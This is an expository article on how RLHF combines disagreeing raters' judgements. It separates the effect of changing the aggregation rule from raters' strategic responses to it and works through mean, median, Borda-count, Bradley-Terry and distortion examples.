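# Separating aggregation effects from rater incentive effects in human feedback

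## How human ratings are combined when a model is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Raters score or compare the model's responses, and developers then adjust the model to give more responses of the kind raters prefer. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact or helpfulness. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one component of post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

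Raters often disagree. In a dataset where four raters judged every pair of responses, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found opposing choices in about 39% of pairs, excluding those where all the raters were indifferent or nearly so. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns such answers into one label, reward or policy. Examples include a mean, a median, a majority vote, or a single model fitted to everybody's answers at once. Changing the rule can alter the trained model by producing a different result from the same ratings, and it may also lead people to give different ratings.

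### From ratings to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. Having a person judge every move would have been too expensive, so they fitted a second neural network to the comparisons and used its predictions instead. As a result, the agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Such a network is called a reward model. It learns from human ratings to predict how good a response is, and developers use it to train another model.

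*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to general requests made of a language model. It described OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the template that most descriptions of RLHF still follow. A team of about 40 raters first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons from about 33,000 prompts, then used it to train the policy, the model that answers users. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting model keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Deep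 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems usually keep updating the preference data and reward models rather than running this sequence once.

The link between a comparison and a reward is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), the reward, and gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

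P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction.

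To fit the reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

over all the comparisons they have. The formula contains the prompt and the two responses, and it contains nothing that identifies the rater. When two people make opposite choices on the same pair, the fit treats both as noisy readings of one shared reward.

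Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This still leaves the problem of combining raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count. Other projects collect no ratings of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model trained against an existing open reward model, so whatever rule was used to combine ratings for that reward model also affects the new model.

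### Where the ratings are combined

Ratings from different people can come together at four places in this process, and one project may combine them at several.

The most visible form of aggregation is merging several raters' labels on a single item. For classification tasks, the usual method is a majority vote, according to *Perspectives in Play* (2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method, which the chip maker NVIDIA used for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. The team kept the three scores that agreed most and discarded the item if those differed by more than 2. Otherwise, it averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. The team kept items that rounded to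 zero in the dataset but did not use them to train reward models.

Suppose five raters give an item the scores −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. NVIDIA's recipe keeps 1, 2 and 2 and gives the label 2, "better". The median of all five is 1, "slightly better". The mean is 0.2, which rounds to a tie, so the item would be dropped from training. The recipe also affects how much disagreement readers of the dataset can see. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between raters (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they credit partly to removing outlying scores and disputed items. The figure therefore measures agreement after much of the dissent has been removed. Combining ratings may also discount some groups' opinions more than others'. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

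Many projects hardly merge labels because most items have only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues report this for InstructGPT and give cost as the reason. The labels are instead combined in the loss, which fits one reward model to all raters' comparisons. If ten people compare A with B and seven choose A, the loss is lowest when σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) equals 0.7, a reward difference of about 0.85, so the fit averages the votes. If a majority vote had first reduced the ten labels to "A", the data would put no upper limit on the difference, and it would grow until something else in training limited it. With one rater per item, the same averaging happens across items, because one rater's preference for short answers and another's for long ones both affect the network parameters that all prompts share.

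Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, looked at how five well-known open projects combined human ratings. All five asked raters for graded scores, then reduced each score to which response the rater preferred, sometimes allowing ties, before fitting the reward model. None of them averaged the ratings explicitly, but training had the same effect as averaging the reduced scores. The result also depends on how ties are handled. Suppose five of ten raters prefer A, two prefer B and three see no difference. Four of the projects used a loss that ignores ties, so their training target would be a 71% preference for A (five out of seven). The fifth counted each tie as half a vote for each side, which gives 65%.

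A pooled fit is thus an aggregation rule even when nobody chose it as one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call it a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", and *Differential Voting* (2026) treats the choice of loss as a normative decision about how to reconcile people who disagree. Under idealised conditions, the fit behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. How much this matters depends on how much a project's raters differ. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters they had trained on. The drop is small, but OpenAI had hired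 these raters through one screening process, so the result is weak evidence about a broader population.

A developer can also keep raters' judgments separate for longer by fitting a reward model for each rater and combining the models' outputs. Conitzer and colleagues propose a version in which a single network also takes a description of the rater as input and predicts that person's score. The developer runs it for a representative sample of people and combines the predicted scores with an explicit formula, which others can inspect and debate. If the predicted scores of three people are 9, 9 and 1 for response A and 6, 6 and 5 for response B, a mean favours A, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person favours B. Combining scores this way assumes that different people's scores are on the same scale. The data don't support that assumption for separate Bradley-Terry fits, because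 adding any constant to all of one person's rewards leaves the fit unchanged. Such a shift wouldn't change how a mean ranks the responses to a prompt, but it could change the ranking under a minimum or a median.

Finally, developers weight raters or filter some out, which gives them a weight of zero. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two early projects. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, it favored candidates who agreed with its own researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic did not filter its raters by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Two companies could therefore use the same loss and the same prompts but combine different sets of opinions. Raters can also be weighted differently without anyone deciding to do so. If the loss counts every comparison equally, a rater who completes twice as many comparisons has twice the influence.

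Coyne traces such differences to an unstated question about what the ratings are for. If raters stand in for the designers, disagreement is noise and a majority vote will often do. If their answers are evidence of what a community thinks, the designers want to measure the spread of opinion, which a single yes or no discards. Raters might also have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, and then the choice of rule becomes a matter of fairness. No aggregation rule is correct for all of these purposes, so developers have good reasons to change the one they use.

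### How a change of rule acts in two ways

Raters may change their ratings in response to the rule that combines them. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who score a response from 0 to 10. One of them thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will give it a 6. If all three report what they think, the average is 5. If she instead gives a 0, the lowest score allowed, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her 3. Her 3 is a sincere rating, the one she would give if it had no effect on the model, her pay or her standing. The 0 is a misreport, a rating that departs from the sincere one to gain something.

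The manoeuvre fails with a median, because the middle value is 6 whether the ratings are 3, 6 and 6 or 0, 6 and 6. In this setting the median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Conitzer and colleagues add the condition that the rater's only aim is to bring the result nearer to her own rating.

Suppose a team has told its raters that it combines their scores by taking the median, and is considering a switch to the mean. The raters' sincere scores for one response are 3, 6 and 6, which have a median of 6 and a mean of 5, so the team expects the switch to lower the response's score by one point. But when it announces the mean and collects new ratings, the first rater gives 0 instead of 3, and the mean is 4. One point of the two-point drop is an aggregation effect, the change in outcome when a different rule is applied to the same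 ratings. The other point is an incentive effect, the change that comes from raters giving different ratings because the announced rule changed. The team could not have found the incentive effect by recalculating the old ratings.

Now consider a switch in the other direction, from the mean to the median. Under the mean, the ratings are 0, 6 and 6, which average 4 and have a median of 6. After the team announces the median, the first rater no longer has a reason to exaggerate and goes back to 3. The median is still 6, so in this case the team could have predicted the new result correctly from the old ratings. Whether changed ratings affect the result depends on the rule the team then applies to them.

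The example is invented, and it assumes a rater who cares about the outcome, knows the rule and can guess what others will say. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance of the rule or of other people's preferences can weaken the temptation to misreport, though they doubt that developers can count on it. The wording of a task may also hint at how answers will be used. Coyne gives the illustration of a question that asks whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all. Many paid raters may not care how the finished model behaves, but they can still have a reason to misreport if their pay or continued work depends on their answers. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, lists strategic rating among the reasons why feedback can differ from what people really prefer, but a possible motive does not show how often people act on it.

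When a new aggregation rule produces a different model, anyone running or judging the feedback study therefore has to work out how much of the difference would have appeared with the ratings unchanged, and how much came from raters answering differently.

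## Defining and calculating the two effects

An aggregation rule matters at two moments in a feedback study. Raters have some rule in mind when they answer, and the team runs a rule on their answers afterwards. The announced rule is the one that raters have heard about, or believe the team will use. The applied rule is the one that the team actually runs. The two usually coincide, but an analyst with a file of ratings can run a different rule on it from the one the raters expected. Write

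Y(applied rule, announced rule)

for the outcome when a team runs the first rule on ratings that people gave with the second in mind. The outcome can be a response's score, a ranking or anything else the team measures. The panel, meaning the group of raters whose ratings the team combines, stays the same throughout, and so do the responses.

Suppose a team moves from rule A to rule B and tells its raters. The outcome was Y(A, A) and becomes Y(B, B). To split the change, the team also needs Y(B, A), the result of running the new rule on the old ratings:

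Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(B, A) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(B, A)]

The first bracket is the aggregation effect. The second is the incentive effect, measured with rule B applied both times.

The incentive effect compares two sets of ratings, and neither set has to be sincere. If raters exaggerate in the same way under both rules, the effect is zero, however much they exaggerate. To measure how much misreporting distorts the result under a single rule, a team would have to compare the actual ratings with sincere ones.

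The same total can also be split by changing the ratings first:

Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)]

Here the incentive effect comes first, measured with the old rule, and the aggregation effect follows, measured on the new ratings. Both equations always hold, yet they can give different amounts for each effect. The difference between them is the interaction:

Interaction = Y(B, B) − Y(B, A) − Y(A, B) + Y(A, A)

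Each path adds the whole interaction to the effect it measures second. The interaction is zero when the new ratings move the results of both rules by the same amount. For example, if news of rule B led every rater to add one point, a mean and a median would both rise by one, so the order of the calculation would not matter.

### Five raters and two rules

Five raters judge one response on a scale from 0 to 10. Their sincere ratings are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. The team has told them it uses the mean, and each rater wants to pull it towards their own view, so they report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The team then announces a switch to the median, and the raters return to their sincere ratings.

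| | Ratings under an announced mean: 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | Ratings under an announced median: 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Team applies the mean | 4 | 4.6 |
| Team applies the median | 0 | 3 |

The response's score falls from 4 to 3, a total change of −1. With the aggregation effect first, the calculation is

aggregation effect = 0 − 4 = −4

incentive effect = 3 − 0 = +3

With the incentive effect first, it is

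incentive effect = 4.6 − 4 = +0.6

aggregation effect = 3 − 4.6 = −1.6

The interaction is 3 − 0 − 4.6 + 4 = 2.4, which equals the difference between the two aggregation effects and also between the two incentive effects.

The order matters this much because the mean depends on every rating, while the median depends only on the middle one. When the raters stop exaggerating, the three low ratings rise by 1, 2 and 3 points and the two high ones fall by 2 and 1. These changes mostly cancel in the mean, which rises by only 0.6. The median rises by 3 because the middle rater's rating does. Exaggeration also widens the gap between the mean and the median, from 1.6 points on the sincere ratings to 4 on the exaggerated ones.

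The score of 0 is lower than any of the five raters thinks the response deserves. The middle rater reported 0 to offset the two 10s in an average, but a median gives those 10s no extra weight for being high, so they don't raise the score above 0. The aggregation effect of −4 is the change that would occur if the team switched rules without telling anyone, but it poorly predicts what happens once the raters know about the switch.

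The starting point matters for the same reason. A team that moves from the median to the mean, and also calculates the aggregation effect first, would find an aggregation effect of +1.6 and an incentive effect of −0.6. Two teams could therefore compare the same rules on the same panel, using the same procedure, and report aggregation effects of very different sizes.

Averaging the two paths is one way to remove the dependence on order. The aggregation effect is then (−4 − 1.6) / 2 = −2.8 and the incentive effect is (3 + 0.6) / 2 = +1.8, which still add up to −1. If the switch goes in the opposite direction, both averages change sign but keep their size.

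Economists meet the same difficulty when they divide a result among several causes. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) point out that when inputs combine non-linearly, the answer often depends on the order in which an analyst removes them. Their remedy builds on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff, which averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Shorrocks (2013) made it the basis of a general framework in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the simple average above. If the team also changed the raters' pay, there would be three inputs, six orders and eight outcomes to calculate.

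However, the average splits the interaction equally between the two effects, and nothing about the raters justifies this. The −2.8 also does not correspond to anything the team could do, whereas −4 is the result of a silent switch. Another option is to keep the interaction as a separate term, as VanderWeele (2013) does for medical and social research in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*. In the five-rater example, this method gives −4 for aggregation, +0.6 for incentives and +2.4 for the interaction. If a study publishes all four outcomes, readers can calculate whichever version they need.

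### Duverger's two effects

The distinction has a long history in the study of elections. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in 1951 that electing whoever wins the most votes in a single round leads to a two-party system. *The Mechanical and Psychological Effects of Electoral Systems* (Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues, 2010) explains his two reasons. The first is the mechanical effect, in which the rule gives small parties too few seats for their votes. The second is what Duverger called the psychological effect, in which voters and politicians anticipate this and change their behaviour, for instance by deserting a party that has no chance.

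The mechanical effect corresponds to the aggregation effect, and the psychological effect corresponds to the incentive effect. The psychological effect is somewhat broader because it also includes parties' decisions not to stand. Similarly, some raters in a feedback study may quit when they learn that the new rule gives them little influence. The team would then be comparing two different panels, and the incentive effect would include the change in who took part.

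Van der Straeten and colleagues turned Duverger's idea into a calculation with four outcomes. They held laboratory elections under a one-round and a two-round system, then also counted each set of votes under the other system's rule. They calculated the effects in both orders and got nearly the same result (a mechanical effect of 22 or 21 percentage points). They noted that it is easy to construct examples where the two orders give different results, as they do for the five raters.

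People voting in a one-round election never cast a second-round vote, so the researchers had to make an assumption for their recount. They assumed that the centrist candidate would win any runoff he reached, as he did in over 95% of the actual ones. Ratings raise a similar problem if the two rules need different kinds of answers from raters. An analyst can calculate a mean or a median from scores of 0 to 10, but cannot calculate the mean score from a record of which response each rater preferred.

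### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call the study of this structure mediation analysis. A treatment can affect an outcome both directly and by changing an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the change of rule is the treatment, the ratings are the mediator, and the resulting score is the outcome. The aggregation effect is a direct effect, and the incentive effect is an indirect effect through the ratings.

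In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally 2001), Pearl uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery if patients took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery if patients went without the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

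In the notation for ratings, the direct effect is Y(B, A) − Y(A, A) and the indirect effect is Y(A, B) − Y(A, A). Both start from the old situation, so they leave out the interaction. For the five raters they are −4 and +0.6, which add up to −3.4, but the total effect is −1. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse indirect effect is −3, because changing the announced rule from the median back to the mean, while still applying the median, lowers the score from 3 to 0. The total is therefore −4 − (−3) = −1, the same as on the path that changes aggregation first.

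Pearl also shows that in linear models the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. But the two effects can interact when a weighted mean replaces a plain mean, even though both rules look linear, because the new weights change how much each person's misreport counts.

The literature uses several names for the same quantities. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe both orders, calling an effect "pure" when it excludes the interaction and "total" when it includes it. Taking aggregation first gives a pure direct effect and a total indirect effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the treatment in place, but notes that one can also define it with the treatment absent. A published "indirect effect" therefore may or may not include the interaction.

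Medicine and ratings differ mainly in whether researchers can observe the crossed outcomes, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B). To learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, a doctor has to withhold the drug, and usually cannot then observe what it would have done for the same patient at the same time. Robins and colleagues explain that researchers can estimate the missing outcome with a formula, but the formula rests partly on an assumption that no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome can test. With ratings, the team can take the median of saved ratings that people gave expecting a mean, and vice versa, so one round of collection under each announced rule supplies all four outcomes.

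This works because a team can separately set the two parts of the rule, what it tells raters and what it computes. Robins and colleagues discuss a medical case with the same feature. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes cause them without affecting blood pressure. A nicotine-free cigarette would then expose smokers to the toxins while leaving their blood pressure as if they did not smoke. A trial of these cigarettes could therefore measure the crossed outcome in real people.

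For ratings, the corresponding conditions are that the announcement affects the result only through the ratings, and that the applied rule does not affect the ratings. The second condition fails if raters see the results between rounds and work out which rule the team is using. It also fails if the team retrains the model while still collecting ratings, because the applied rule then shapes the responses that raters see next. Applying a new rule to the old ratings would not show how those later responses and their ratings would have differed.

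The crossed outcomes also describe things an organisation might do. Pearl imagines a firm that wants to know what it would gain by hiding a decision from a competitor, or by bluffing that it had made one. A team that secretly applies the median while its raters expect the mean gets Y(median, mean). If it announces the median but keeps using the mean, it gets Y(mean, median). An analyst can calculate both without deceiving anyone, provided that the team used whichever rule it announced each time it collected ratings.

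### Choosing the outcome

Van der Straeten and colleagues stress that the size of mechanical and psychological effects depends on the criterion a researcher chooses and on what the voters want. Duverger was concerned with parties and their seats. For elections with a single winner, Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2012), in *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections*, measured how often the winner was the candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head. Researchers studying feedback face a similar choice, and the same ratings can support quite different conclusions depending on the criterion.

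The simplest outcome is the label on a single response. In the earlier example, three raters had sincere scores of 3, 6 and 6, and the result fell from 6 to 4 when the team switched from the median to the mean and one rater exaggerated. If the team accepts any response scoring at least 5, the response passes under the mean of the old ratings and the median of the new ones, but fails under the mean of the new ones. Neither change alone alters the label, but together they reverse it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a similar medical case, in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

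A team may care less about a response's score than about which response ranks higher or how well the result matches what raters sincerely think. The next table applies these criteria to the five raters, assuming that they all give a second response a 2 and care about each response's score separately.

| Outcome | Mean, announced mean | Median, announced mean | Mean, announced median | Median, announced median |
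|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the first response | 4 | 0 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Does it rank above the second? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average distance from sincere ratings | 3 | 4.6 | 3.12 | 2.8 |
| Average squared distance from sincere ratings | 11 | 31.8 | 10.64 | 13.2 |

The ranking is the same before and after the switch to the median. A team that applied the median to its old ratings would have expected the two responses to change places, but they would not, because raters who knew about the new rule would rate differently. If everyone had given the second response 3.5 instead of 2, the median would put it ahead on both the old and the new ratings, and the resulting change in ranking would be entirely an aggregation effect.

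The last two rows measure welfare in a limited sense, as the distance between the final score and each person's sincere rating. Switching to the median reduces the average distance slightly, from 3 to 2.8. With aggregation first, the new rule increases the average distance by 1.6 and the change in ratings reduces it by 1.8. With incentives first, the change to sincere ratings increases it by 0.12 and the new rule reduces it by 0.32. Whether each effect helps or harms therefore depends on the order. The full switch reduces welfare if we use average squared distance instead, which rises from 11 to 13.2.

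Each measure favors one aggregation rule, because the median of the sincere ratings always gives the smallest average distance and their mean always gives the smallest average squared distance. Both measures require the sincere ratings. In this example, raters report them when the team announces that it will use the median, but a team that had only ever announced a mean would not have them.

The trained policy's behaviour matters most to users and is also the most expensive to compare. Each of the four outcomes requires its own training run, often with a new reward model, and two runs on identical labels can differ by chance. Training depends only on the score gaps between responses to a prompt, so a large effect on scores may disappear if the new rule lowers all of those scores by the same amount, and a small effect that reverses a ranking can matter more.

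### Raters who have only beliefs about the rule

Many teams tell their raters nothing about aggregation. The notation still applies, with the raters' beliefs in place of the announced rule. Raters may hold different beliefs, so b stands for the mixture across the panel. If the team changes from rule A to rule B and no rater finds out, the outcome goes from Y(A, b) to Y(B, b), and the whole change is an aggregation effect. An incentive effect appears only if beliefs change, which may happen when raters hear a rumour, even if the team has kept its rule.

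Suppose the team applies the mean without saying so, and only the two raters with high opinions guess it. They each report 10 while the others answer sincerely, so the ratings are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, with a mean of 5.2 and a median of 3. When the team announces a switch to the median, the two raters give their sincere ratings of 8 and 9, and the median remains 3. The total change is −2.2, and it is all aggregation effect if that effect is calculated first. The panel, its sincere opinions and both applied rules are the same as in the original example, where the total change was −1 and the incentive effect was +3.

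A team's first announcement of its rule can also affect ratings by telling raters how their scores are combined. If this team had kept the mean and disclosed it, the other three raters might also have begun to exaggerate, and the score would have fallen from 5.2 to 4 without any change of rule. A study that compares uninformed raters under rule A with informed raters under rule B therefore counts the effect of disclosure as part of the incentive effect. To separate the two, the team also needs ratings from people who know that it uses rule A.

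## Measuring the effect of the rule on ratings already collected

A team that has saved its ratings can measure the aggregation effect, Y(B, A) − Y(A, A), by running rule B on them, without collecting new ratings. This procedure is called re-aggregation.

### Running the comparison

Re-aggregating ratings under a different rule requires the individual answers. Each row should record the prompt, the responses shown, the rater's ID and the rater's answer on its original scale. A team that kept only merged labels cannot recover the individual answers, because a label of "A" could come from a 5–0 vote or a 3–2 vote. The team should also keep the answers that its quality filters removed, since the filters are part of the aggregation rule.

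The team then holds everything except the rule constant, using the same prompts, responses, and training and test split for both rules. Merging the test labels with rule A would favor a reward model trained on rule A's labels, so it is fairer to test against individual raters' answers. Kagrecha and colleagues divided the raters as well as the questions. Twenty people supplied the answers that went into each rule, and another 19 supplied the answers used to judge the results.

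Some rules drop items that raters disagree on, which changes the training set as well as the labels. In that case the team can report the effect on the items that both rules keep, then with the dropped items included.

For each rule, the team fits a reward model with the same settings and the same random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and any random starting values. Results vary with the seed, so the team repeats the comparison with five seeds and checks whether the average of the five paired differences is large compared with the variation between seeds.

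The results can differ in labels, rankings and policies. For labels, the team counts the items whose label changed. For rankings, it counts how often the two reward models put a pair of responses in opposite orders, and how often the top response changes. For policies, it trains one with each reward model, using the same penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raters then compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which.

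To estimate the uncertainty, the team should resample raters rather than single answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Suppose 40 raters give 1,000 answers each, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The average of all 40,000 answers is then about as precise as an average of 785 independent ones. In a bootstrap, the team draws 40 raters at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of a rater's answers each time that rater is drawn, runs both rules on this new panel, and records the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. Few teams have the compute to fit 1,000 pairs of reward models, but they can run all 1,000 repetitions for labels and a few dozen for reward models.

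### Why a pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count

For most projects, the existing rule is the pooled Bradley-Terry fit. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this fit ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that can give any response any score. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

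The reason lies in how the fit balances its errors. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between responses x and y that x wins. At the lowest loss, every response x satisfies

sum over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of p(x, y)

where y runs over all the other responses. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for x, and the right side is the number it actually had, counting each pair once. Now add ½ to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The number of wins is the Borda count, apart from a change of scale.

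Suppose five raters rank three responses. Three of them rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. Each rater gives a response one point for every other response ranked below it:

A = 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

B = 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

C = 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B has the highest Borda count, but A wins a majority against each of B and C, by three votes to two. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the 15 comparisons gives rewards of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, with C set to 0.

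| Comparison | Raters who chose the first response | Probability predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit ranks B above A, although a majority prefers A. One reward per response cannot reproduce all three percentages, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's reward above A's. If the team had never shown C to anyone, A would have ranked first. The choice of which responses to sample therefore affects the ranking even when one of them is nobody's first choice.

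The fitted ranking also depends on how often the team compares each pair. If it compares A with B more than twice as often as it compares either of them with C, A comes first in the fit, even though no rater has changed their mind. Before attributing a difference to the rule, the team should check how often each pair appears in the file, and perhaps run the fit again with equal weight on every pair.

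A panel of five is also weak evidence about a larger population. If we resample these five raters, Borda count and majority comparison choose different winners in only about 35% of the new panels. In the rest, either at least four raters favour A or at most two do, and both rules choose the same winner. With 500 raters in the same proportions, the two rules would choose different winners in over 99% of resampled panels.

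### Rules that use the strength of a preference

Rankings do not show how much better a rater finds one response than another. Suppose the same five people also score the responses from 0 to 10. The majority scores A, B and C at 9, 7 and 2, and the minority, which strongly dislikes A, scores them at 1, 9 and 6. If the majority's scores were instead 10, 4 and 1 and the minority's were 5, 7 and 6, the minority's objection to A would be mild, but everyone's ranking would be the same.

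| Rule | A, B and C if the objection to A is strong | Winner | A, B and C if it is mild | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 6, 7, 2 | B | 6, 7, 2 | B |
| Majority comparisons won | 2, 1, 0 | A | 2, 1, 0 | A |
| Mean score | 5.8, 7.8, 3.6 | B | 8, 5.2, 3 | A |
| Median score | 9, 7, 2 | A | 10, 4, 1 | A |
| Mean score in the worst-off group | 1, 7, 2 | B | 5, 4, 1 | A |

When the objection weakens, the winner changes from B to A under the mean and the worst-off-group rule. It cannot change under Borda count or majority comparison, because they use only the rankings. The median uses scores, but three of the five raters agree here, so it equals their score and the minority has no influence. The worst-off-group rule also requires someone to define the groups. In this example, raters who share a ranking form a group, but a team could group the same raters by age or country and get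 a different winner.

The rankings are the same in both cases, but B has the higher mean in one and A in the other, so no method that uses only the rankings can always choose the response with the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even with unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For low-income students, the information may decide whether they can afford college. Including it gives the higher average benefit, but a system that follows Borda count would leave it out.

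Borda count in effect replaces a person's score for a response with its position among all the responses that person judged. This reduces the influence of extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard that as a fault in the Pell Grant case, but warn that a system which favours whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. They also show that Borda count and the mean produce the same ranking if raters' departures from the average score behave like random noise of the same kind for every response.

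### How far comparisons can fall short of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average welfare a method can lose by learning from comparisons alone. Welfare is how much a person values the response they receive, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible.

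They assumed that each person chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's value for a response and β measures how reliably they choose the one they value more. At β = 5, someone who values two responses at 0.6 and 0.4 chooses the first about 73% of the time. "Wrong" choices are more common when a preference is weak, so the percentages contain some information about how strong the preferences are.

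The information is incomplete, however. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Their proof uses a population like the following. About 20% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, the few reliable votes for the special response balance the many hesitant votes against it, and every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average value of 0.2, against 0.08 for any other, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it.

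Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mix of responses, that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. For the pooled Bradley-Terry fit, Gölz and colleagues could prove only a weaker guarantee, the square of the same expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. They also showed that the pooled fit's actual worst case is worse than Nash learning's.

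Those figures apply when the policy can move any distance from the starting model. With a limit on that distance, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly every comparison involves a response that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but puts the two remaining responses in the wrong order. The policy has to stay close to the starting model, so it can only produce one of those two. If a team's pairing of responses is unbalanced enough, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. The guarantee for Nash learning still holds in all these cases.

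A rule with a better worst case can still do worse on some datasets. With the five raters above, Nash learning would always output A, since A wins every majority comparison. If the minority strongly dislikes A, A's mean score is 5.8, while the Borda winner's is 7.8.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on real ratings and examined which groups lose from it. They used 3,369 people's scores for four coffees. They turned each training rater's scores into a single comparison and evaluated the learned policies on held-out raters' scores. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, they compared the group's average score with the highest average that any single permitted mix of coffees could give that group.

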